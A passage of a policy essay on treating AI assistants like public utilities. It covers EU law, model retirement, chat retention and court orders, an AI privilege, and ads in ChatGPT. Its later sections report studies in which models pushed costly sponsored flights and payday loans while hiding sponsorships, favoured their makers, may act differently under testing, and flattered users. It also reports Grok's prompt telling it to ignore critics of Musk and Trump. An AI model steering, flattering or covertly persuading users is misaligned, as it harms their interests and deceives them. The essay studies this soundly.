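The European Union already has a law against some of these practices. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on very large platform companies, which it calls "gatekeepers". It restricts their freedom to favour their own products, force customers to take one product with another, or offer unfair terms of access. The duties apply only to services that fall in a category listed in the law and that the European Commission has designated.

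No AI assistant appears to have been designated in its own right under the EU's Digital Markets Act by early December 2026. The European Commission published its first review of the law on 28 April 2026 and decided against adding generative AI to the list of services the law covers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Commission thought it was too early to change the law. But the list already includes "virtual assistants", a category that lawmakers wrote with products like Siri and Alexa in mind. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission considers some AI services eligible for that category. The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

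The DMA also affects AI through products it already covers. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android's features as Gemini has. According to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026), Google has until June 2027 to comply, and must share anonymised search data with competitors by the end of 2026. The order resembles *Carterfone*, with the phone's operating system in place of AT&T's network. It helps ChatGPT compete with Gemini on Android phones, but it gives an operator like Windsurf no right to buy access to the models behind either assistant.

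On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under a different European law, the Digital Services Act, which deals mainly with risks to the public. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, but it does not have to serve every operator equally. Search engines are also a category under the DMA, so the Commission could try to use the same function to designate ChatGPT under that law.

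Industry groups want regulators to hold back from applying the DMA to generative AI. According to a study for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, regulators would create a "taxonomy trap" if they forced generative AI into the DMA's categories. Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'*, presents the study's alternative, which is to rely on ordinary competition law and act after a company has done harm. The concern about categories is reasonable, given how long American regulators argued over whether broadband was an information service. But competition cases usually take years, and Windsurf's trouble was over in six weeks. In the United States, a case might also fail, because antitrust law often lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with a competitor.

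### When individuals lose a model

Providers can also close a model to people who use an assistant directly. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, only to selected partners in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. It did so because the model can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. A carrier could refuse dangerous cargo, and a provider has at least as good a reason to keep such a tool from people it does not know.

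The harder question is how Anthropic chooses among trustworthy organizations. Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in Anthropic. There is an innocent explanation, since these companies run software that much of the world depends on and so have a lot to protect. But a small security firm with good safeguards might ask why it has to wait. Under the neutrality draft, Anthropic would have to publish its refusal policy and be ready to show that its investors met the same standard as everyone else. That would be a useful check on selective release without requiring Anthropic to open the model to the public.

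The government caused the loss of access to Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, it barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the order.

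A duty to serve would not have kept Fable 5 available to foreigners, because a lawful order overrides any such duty. But the order did not cover American users, and a court might have asked whether Anthropic could have restored their access sooner by checking identities. Many of them would then have had to send their passports to a private company to use a chatbot. Treating everyone alike avoided that, but it left people the government had no objection to without the model for 19 days.

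OpenAI chose to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and users who preferred the older model's warmer manner protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Some people had talked to it daily and felt they were losing a companion.

Under a rule like section 214, OpenAI would have needed permission to retire GPT-4o if doing so impaired the service. Newer models were better at most tasks, so a regulator would have had to decide whether a model's personality is part of the service. It would also have had to consider that the warmth people missed was close to a known fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Making a company run an old model indefinitely would be expensive and could keep such faults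 in use. A fixed notice period would at least have spared users the sudden loss of August 2025 and given them time to save their conversations and try another assistant.

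## Chat records: what providers may keep and use

People who were attached to GPT-4o could save their conversations before OpenAI retired it, but OpenAI also had copies. The woman with $8,000 of credit card debt has told an assistant about her pay and perhaps her divorce. The provider may want to use that conversation to train its next model or search it for signs of crime, and a court may want it as evidence. Each of these uses has caused a dispute since 2025.

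### Training on conversations

Until August 2025 Anthropic stood out from its competitors by not training on consumers' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Existing users saw a pop-up with the training switch already on. They had until 8 October to choose, and after that they could not continue using Claude until they did.

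Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if the user declines. The new terms applied only to new chats and old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic also promised not to use deleted chats in future training, but that does not help someone whose chat has already been used to train a model.

Anthropic said the change would benefit users because their conversations would improve Claude's reasoning and make its safety filters less likely to flag harmless requests. That may be true of users as a group, but an individual gains almost nothing from contributing her own chats and bears the risk of a leak. If Anthropic had expected most people to agree for the common good, it could have left the switch off and asked them to turn it on.

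Even if a user declines to have their chats used for training, Anthropic may still train on conversations that it flags for safety review or that the user submits as feedback, according to a ConductAtlas summary of the policy that took effect in January 2026.

OpenAI also trains on consumers' chats unless they turn this off in their settings. Google said on its Gemini help pages in 2025 that it could keep chats read by its human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The policies may permit more than the companies actually do.

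By default, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business customers' data. If the woman asks about her loan in a chat window on the lender's website, the provider behind it will probably not train on her words, although the lender may keep them. OpenAI may train on the same question if she types it into ChatGPT, unless she has opted out in the settings.

### The New York Times and deleted chats

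The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and they feared that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI save everything. She asked if it could instead set aside the chats that users had deleted, or make them anonymous. By May OpenAI had not said it would do so without an order. Wang's 13 May order, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), required the company to keep all output records it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

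OpenAI normally erased a deleted chat within 30 days. VentureBeat reports that it stopped doing so in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June. During those three weeks, someone could delete a chat about an illness and wrongly believe it would soon be gone. Wang's order did not forbid OpenAI from telling users sooner.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not cover schools and large companies on the Edu and Enterprise plans, or businesses with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their requests or the replies. Other users could avoid the order only by not using the service.

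Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users deleted chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). No doubt some did, but people also delete chats for many ordinary reasons.

The publishers later agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the records of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

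The Decoder reports that the publishers had asked to search 120 million chats and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over the full 20 million and proposed to search them for conversations involving the publishers. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 Stein affirmed her decision, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records from before it installed a filter against copying.

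OpenAI told users that the Times was invading their privacy. According to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, the Times replied that OpenAI itself would anonymize the chats and that a protective order would restrict their use. These safeguards were real, but someone who describes her divorce, job and town in detail may identify herself without giving her name.

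In October 2026 OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one chat in 830,000, but the figure comes from one side and leaves out close paraphrase. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. In early November the judge had yet to rule on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

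In 1880 the Missouri Supreme Court rejected a demand for several people's telegrams because it amounted to a general search. Wang's orders affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order for the sample is easier to defend, because the publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT copied articles, and a random sample is a good way to measure that. Searching only for chats that mentioned the Times would have missed those in which ChatGPT copied its articles without naming the newspaper.

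The preservation order is harder to justify. The sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so it contained no chats written while the order was in force. If the publishers needed to know whether deleted chats differed from the rest, OpenAI could have saved an anonymous sample of them.

OpenAI fought for its users' privacy, but it also had an interest in keeping evidence from the publishers. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". His point applies well to keeping chats for years, though a provider can hardly run a chat service without handling them.

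### Thirty days for safety

The Times's order did not cover businesses with zero data retention, but in June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced that it would keep all requests to these models, and their replies, for 30 days. The rule applied even to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Companies that had zero retention could keep it only by staying on older models.

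Anthropic's reason for requiring data logs was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. OpenAI's head of product policy gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and which security tools can detect remote access in another. Either question could come from an honest engineer, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

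In this dispute, the retention mainly benefited potential victims of an attack. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and said it posed "real risks to our business success", which makes the safety reason more believable than it would be if the rule were profitable. The company also promised not to train on the retained data and to log any staff access. A commenter in lebovic's online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists the exceptions as safety investigations and legal requirements.

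The second exception connects this dispute with the Times's lawsuit. If a provider keeps chats for 30 days, a court can order it to hand them over or to keep them longer, but a court cannot order it to hand over chats it never stored. A law firm that trusts Anthropic completely might still not want its clients' secrets in a record that someone else could demand.

On 19 August OpenAI described a system that would look for patterns of misuse without giving the company access to customers' data. The data would stay on the customer's computers, or OpenAI would store it encrypted, with the customer holding the keys. OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety warning. Anthropic was already developing something similar with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack.

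At the start of September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It is introducing the system in stages from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible businesses can use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention, though Anthropic may withdraw this option. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal after pushback from business customers.

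Business customers therefore got a better arrangement within three months, partly because a competitor offered one. Neither company has offered it to individuals. OpenAI's system excludes even people who pay for ChatGPT Pro, and Anthropic's is for organisations.

A ban on unjust discrimination might help individuals get zero retention of their chats. In the party-ticket dispute, a railroad could sell cheaper fares to groups because any group could buy them. By the same reasoning, a provider that sells zero retention to businesses might have to sell it to any individual who pays the extra cost and accepts the same monitoring.

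### Telegrams, telephone records and chats

In nineteenth-century Iowa, it was a crime for a telegraph clerk to reveal a telegram to an outsider, but apparently not to profit from it secretly. Training an AI model on chat records is more like the latter, since the company uses the words without showing them to anyone. A secrecy law copied from the telegraph era would probably allow it.

Section 222 of the Communications Act is stricter about use, requiring a telephone company to get a customer's approval before using her calling records for most purposes beyond her service. The FCC once interpreted this as requiring opt-in consent, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1999 on First Amendment grounds because the FCC had not shown that an opt-out would be inadequate to protect privacy. A legislature that wanted to require opt-in consent for AI training would therefore need evidence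 that people overlook or misunderstand the opt-out.

What a provider may keep and use from AI chats depends mostly on its own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises, but the company can usually change them for the future, as Anthropic did. Some state laws let people demand deletion of their data, but Wang's order overrode such laws.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may offer more protection. It restricts when services that carry or store the public's messages may disclose the contents, but Congress wrote it with services like email in mind. The recipient of a message can consent to its disclosure, and the provider is arguably the recipient when someone writes to an assistant. The Act's protection for data stored with a computing service also depends on what else the service may do with the contents, so a provider whose terms let it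 train on chats may have weakened its users' claim to that protection.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

On 5 June 2025, the day OpenAI told users about the preservation order, Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege", writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". A *privilege* lets someone keep a relevant communication out of evidence. Courts grant privileges sparingly because withholding evidence can hide the truth. When the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, nearly every state already had one, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality.

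*Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of 12 cases that used chats as evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). He reasoned in part that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could hardly expect confidentiality after agreeing to Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company train on chats and disclose them to the authorities.

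A Texas court reached the opposite conclusion and protected consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*. Some lawyers argue that an assistant is only a tool, like a notepad, so using one to prepare a case should not give the other side access to the notes.

The case for protecting chat records is strongest for people who cannot get a lawyer. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) describes public defenders in San Francisco who risked jail for contempt rather than accept more cases, and people accused of minor crimes who had no lawyer. Defendants who ask ChatGPT about a plea because they cannot afford a lawyer may be creating evidence for the prosecutor, while those who can afford one can ask the same questions in confidence.

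Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, accepts that protecting chats might encourage people to be frank about things they are ashamed of or cannot afford to discuss with a professional, but considers a general privilege premature and unworkable and warns that it would "entrench corporate opacity". In early December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations held by the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had tried to keep the chats secret. A broad privilege could have stopped them from using the chats to show what ChatGPT had told the shooter.

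A legislature could avoid much of this problem by giving the privilege only to the user, and only when someone wants to use her chats against her. A provider could not invoke it to defend itself. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, proposes a narrower rule that would give people who represent themselves the protection that lawyers' private notes on a case already have, and extend it to the AI's replies. This would help poor defendants without covering every chatbot conversation.

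Neither version would stop a provider from training on the chats. Lawyers and doctors also have a duty of confidentiality, which limits what they may do with a client's secrets outside court, but Altman's comparison leaves this out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* suggests that technical design may protect users better than courts can. No privilege is needed to keep a chat from a provider that never stores it or cannot read it, though a court could still ask the user for her copy.

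### Julie Cohen's objection to the utility model

These disputes concern what providers do with information, while most public utility rules concern who gets a service and at what price. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that the utility model is therefore poorly suited to the data behind generative AI. Cohen regards companies' huge training datasets as infrastructure themselves. What companies include in them affects what every later model can do.

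Cohen compares this with electricity. Utility law could require a power company to serve everyone at a fair price, but it mostly let the company choose between coal and wind. Lawmakers needed separate environmental laws to limit pollution. Similarly, a rule giving everyone equal access to an assistant would not affect what material its provider used to build it.

Much of that material comes from websites and apps designed to hold people's attention and collect data about them. Cohen links this to two faults in AI models, which present false statements as fact and sometimes produce cruel or antisocial text. Equal access would spread both faults more widely. Cohen's remedies include compulsory disclosure of where training data came from. They also include rules to keep three kinds of data out of the supply altogether, as regulators do with hazardous chemicals: data about what holds people's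 attention, paid promotional content, and material from coordinated fake accounts.

The argument is persuasive about how data can shape a model. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the fault. A duty to serve everyone would not have prevented this, because a provider can flatter all its users equally. Cohen's explanation for false statements is less convincing, because a model trained on accurate data can still learn to guess when it lacks an answer. Separating attention-seeking text from the rest of the internet would also be much harder than identifying a banned chemical.

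Cohen's argument also implies that applying utility remedies to chats could harm users. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest sharing training data so that smaller companies can compete. If a regulator treated OpenAI's chat records as an essential input and opened them to competitors on equal terms, the rule would be fair to businesses but could leave the woman worse off, because more companies would have her account of her debts.

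But the law of carriers and utilities has always covered more than access. Telegraph secrecy laws and section 222 have governed what a company could do with information it received because people needed its service. These laws offer little guidance on how to build a good dataset, Cohen's main subject. Section 222 is a useful starting point for the narrower question of what a provider may do with a user's own chats, provided that a new law covers the words themselves and treats training as a separate use.

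## Advertising in ChatGPT: steering users' choices

A provider can also make money from a conversation by using it to choose an advertisement. OpenAI began doing this in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI promises that the ads do not affect what ChatGPT tells people. That promise matters more than the ads to the woman with the 14 percent loan offer, because she can ignore a lender's ad but would struggle to recognise a slanted answer.

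### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, but not on more expensive plans. When OpenAI began testing ads, free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI labels every ad and places it apart from the reply. In its example, someone planning a potluck gets tips and, separately, a listing for an enchilada kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but do not see anyone's chats.

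At launch, OpenAI chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads she had responded to. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a narrower method, in which ChatGPT uses the current topic, the user's rough location and her device type, and draws on more of her activity only if she opts in. The accounts may differ because they describe different places, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that the data it uses can depend on the country and the user's settings.

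A question about a loan might bring up a lender's ad. OpenAI said in February that it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, but it did not mention debt.

The system's design supports OpenAI's promise about answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies. The ad system uses a language model to read the conversation and propose suitable ads, so the conversation can affect which ads appear while the reply stays unaffected by them. This makes it unlikely that a lender's payment changes a particular answer, but it does not rule out slower effects. OpenAI earns more when people use ChatGPT to shop, and it could train later models to encourage shopping even if those models never see an advertiser's name. There is no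 sign that it has done so, but outsiders cannot inspect the training.

The incentive to steer users is growing. By the end of August, ads were earning $1 billion a year at the current rate, and OpenAI planned to let businesses deal with users in "more native ways". In October it announced picture ads that would first appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These ads are also labeled, but the more closely an ad resembles the conversation around it, the more users depend on the label to recognize it as an ad.

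Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries on its search pages, before OpenAI put any in ChatGPT. It extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, though it left itself room to reconsider. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, his company xAI's assistant. Paid suggestions would remove the separation that OpenAI's promise depends on.

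### When the instructions favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks the model itself to promote a sponsor. They had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel company. The instructions named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged the model to favour them, but did not order it to. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend either a cheaper one or an otherwise similar sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran each version of the test 100 times and picked the sponsors at random, so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

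Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a rule against lying would not have applied to any of this behavior.

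| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship. Grok showed the opposite pattern. A company that tested its assistant for only one of these faults could easily miss the other.

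The models recommended the sponsored flight less often to customers who seemed poor (49 percent) than to those who seemed well off (64 percent), but they did not protect poor customers from worse products. When the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described money troubles, GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71 percent of the time.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them new to the experiment, and got similar results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". This method could also count a warning as promotion, but their check of 30 replies suggested such errors were rare.

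They also found that when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation, the ten new models chose the sponsored flight only 1.0 percent of the time, down from 46.9 percent. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53 percent to zero. The woman could likewise ask for a table showing the total cost of every loan. But the models in the experiment had data on both flights. If a lender's chat window has data only on that lender's own loans, a table will not show the cheaper credit union.

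These results show what an operator could do with a few sentences of instructions. They do not describe ChatGPT's ads, because OpenAI says it does not give its model such instructions. A company also cannot ensure honest recommendations just by telling the model to give them. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when Wu and colleagues told it to consider only the customer's interests.

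### How models treat their makers

Providers have a stake in some answers even when nobody has paid to influence them. OpenAI's published rules for its models say the assistant must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic's equivalent says the company does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models follow such principles. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 unflattering news stories involving those companies, using 25 forms of question. Other AI models then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company.

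Finke and Casper tested whether a company's models were kinder to their maker than to its rivals. They adjusted for how each story and each model usually scored, because a kind reply may only reflect a mild story or a model that is kind to everyone. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the most possible. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The xAI figure equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

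In one reply, Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. It called this "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed, and told the user that her dealings with the company needed "no changes". Someone reading only that reply could take it for a fair judgement, because the pattern appears only when many replies are compared.

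Each of the four companies' newest model was its least biased. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting a test and behave differently when they do.

Favouritism can also affect answers to questions that do not seem to be about the model's maker. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. The right answer does not depend on the company, but Claude models gave a lower probability when it was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its faults.

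Nobody has established why models favour their makers. A company might train them to do so deliberately, or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. There is also evidence that a model's name can be enough to cause the bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, found that models reversed their preferences between companies when researchers gave them a false identity. Models told they were "Kingo", an invented assistant, preferred Kingo's maker, which was also invented. A law that punished only deliberate favouritism would miss unintended bias, so it would make more sense to test what models do than to ask what their makers intended.

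### Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump

In one well-documented case, a written instruction caused the bias. In February 2025, users of Grok 3 found a line in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) telling Grok to ignore sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk was then working for President Trump, and xAI had advertised Grok as an assistant that seeks the truth.

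Users discovered the line because Grok displayed its reasoning and would repeat its instructions on request. They posted what they found on X, Musk's social network. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without approval and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. If his account is right, one employee could change Grok's answers to every user about the company's owner without anyone inside the company stopping it.

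People noticed another change even faster. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatment. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Publishing these prompts is an easy safeguard that other providers could copy, but it reveals only written instructions. If xAI had trained Grok to disregard the same sources, the prompt would not have shown it, and users would have had to detect the bias by asking many similar questions about Musk and other public figures and comparing the answers.

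### Whether users notice

People are not good at spotting advertising inside a chatbot's answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Many failed to notice the ads, and participants tended to prefer replies with hidden ads. Adding ads lowered the chatbot's scores on some standard tests by only about 2 percent, so users could not rely on a drop in quality to detect them.

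An advertiser usually wants one purchase, but a company might instead try to change what people believe over time. The largest test of this so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, participants were randomly divided into groups. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

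The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert effect could be zero, since the margin of error runs from about −2 to 4 points, though a broader measure of opinion did shift slightly.

This is partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions to prompt more discussion of the economy. Even so, 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The rest usually saw only a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else, which is a weak form of persuasion.

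People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues conclude that a provider would struggle to influence people strongly without their noticing, and might lose customers by trying.

This is reassuring about political manipulation but much less so about shopping. A chatbot promoting basic income has to wait for the subject to become relevant, whereas the woman asks for a loan recommendation herself. She probably has no firm opinion about lenders, so the assistant needs only to name one first, and it may have only one chance to do so.

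### Fair to lenders, bad for the borrower

For an assistant that ranks loans, a ban on unjust discrimination could mean that every seller may buy a place on the same terms, which is roughly what Ohio wanted for travel sites on Google's results pages. Suppose an assistant offers every lender a place in its recommendations for a fee of 3 percent of each loan, or $240 on the woman's $8,000. Three lenders accept, charging 14, 16 and 18 percent. A credit union that would lend to her at 10 percent cannot afford the fee and declines. The assistant then recommends the 14 percent loan as the cheapest of the three. The rule has protected the lenders from unequal treatment, but over five years the woman pays about $3,170 in interest instead of about $2,200, a difference of about $970.

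Non-discrimination could instead mean judging every product, including the provider's own, by the same standard. The Digital Markets Act takes this approach to large platforms' rankings of their own services. This is better for the woman if the standard is the total cost of the loan. But an assistant that ranked every loan by its commission would also be applying a single standard, and would consistently recommend the loans that paid it most. To protect her, the law would have to prohibit payment from affecting the ranking. Such a rule concerns the quality of the advice she gets as much as equality among sellers, so it goes partway towards the duty of loyalty that a fiduciary owes.

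One practical advantage of equal treatment is that outsiders can test for it. A regulator could describe the same loan to an assistant hundreds of times, changing only the lender's name. If the provider's own loan, or a sponsor's, came first more often than chance would allow, the assistant would be favouring it. The experiments on airlines and AI companies used the same method. But the regulator would have to publish its methods in detail, because small technical choices can change the result. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight test, they found a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 or so, because the AI model used to score the replies had run out of space before giving its scores.

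This kind of test can detect favouritism but not bad advice in general. For example, an assistant would pass if it told everyone to take the longest loan available, regardless of the lender.

### Labels and their limits

Disclosure is the lightest remedy, and American law already requires some of it. The Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on payments that customers do not know about. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 to settle the Commission's charges that it sold higher places in rankings it called objective. A provider whose AI assistant did the same would face the same legal risk.

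In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) would go further and require assistants to disclose any interest that would lead a reasonable person to doubt their advice. An assistant whose owner had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when someone asked about a loan. Grok would have to tell people who asked about Musk that he owns its maker. Erickson accepts that such notices might make people trust assistants less, but thinks candour could build more trust in the long run.

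People should trust a biased adviser less, and the greater danger is that they will not adjust enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the researchers made them disclose this, the advisers exaggerated more, apparently because they felt the warning excused them. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than those who received no warning.

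An AI model may not respond to a disclosure rule as a human adviser does, but its user might well make the same mistake as the adviser's client. Claude's answers about the AI bubble show how little a warning can achieve. When the investment was in Anthropic, the answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. The user had a reason to doubt the estimate but would not know how far to correct it.

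A provider should not rely on the model to disclose sponsorships, because models in the flight experiment often failed to mention them. It can build the label into the screen instead, as OpenAI does for its ads. The label should also state what the recommendation leaves out. If it read "We compared three lenders, all of which pay us, and did not check credit unions," the woman would know to check credit unions herself, whereas the word "Sponsored" would tell her only that somebody paid.

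A provider can also disclose only what it knows about. It can tell users about a fee from a lender, but it cannot warn them about favouritism in its model that it has never looked for. A law could require large providers to test for such favouritism before each release and publish the results. The results would help journalists and rival companies more than the woman, who is unlikely to read a test report before asking about a loan, but having to publish embarrassing results would give providers a reason to reduce the favouritism.

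## Fiduciary duties: loyalty instead of equal treatment

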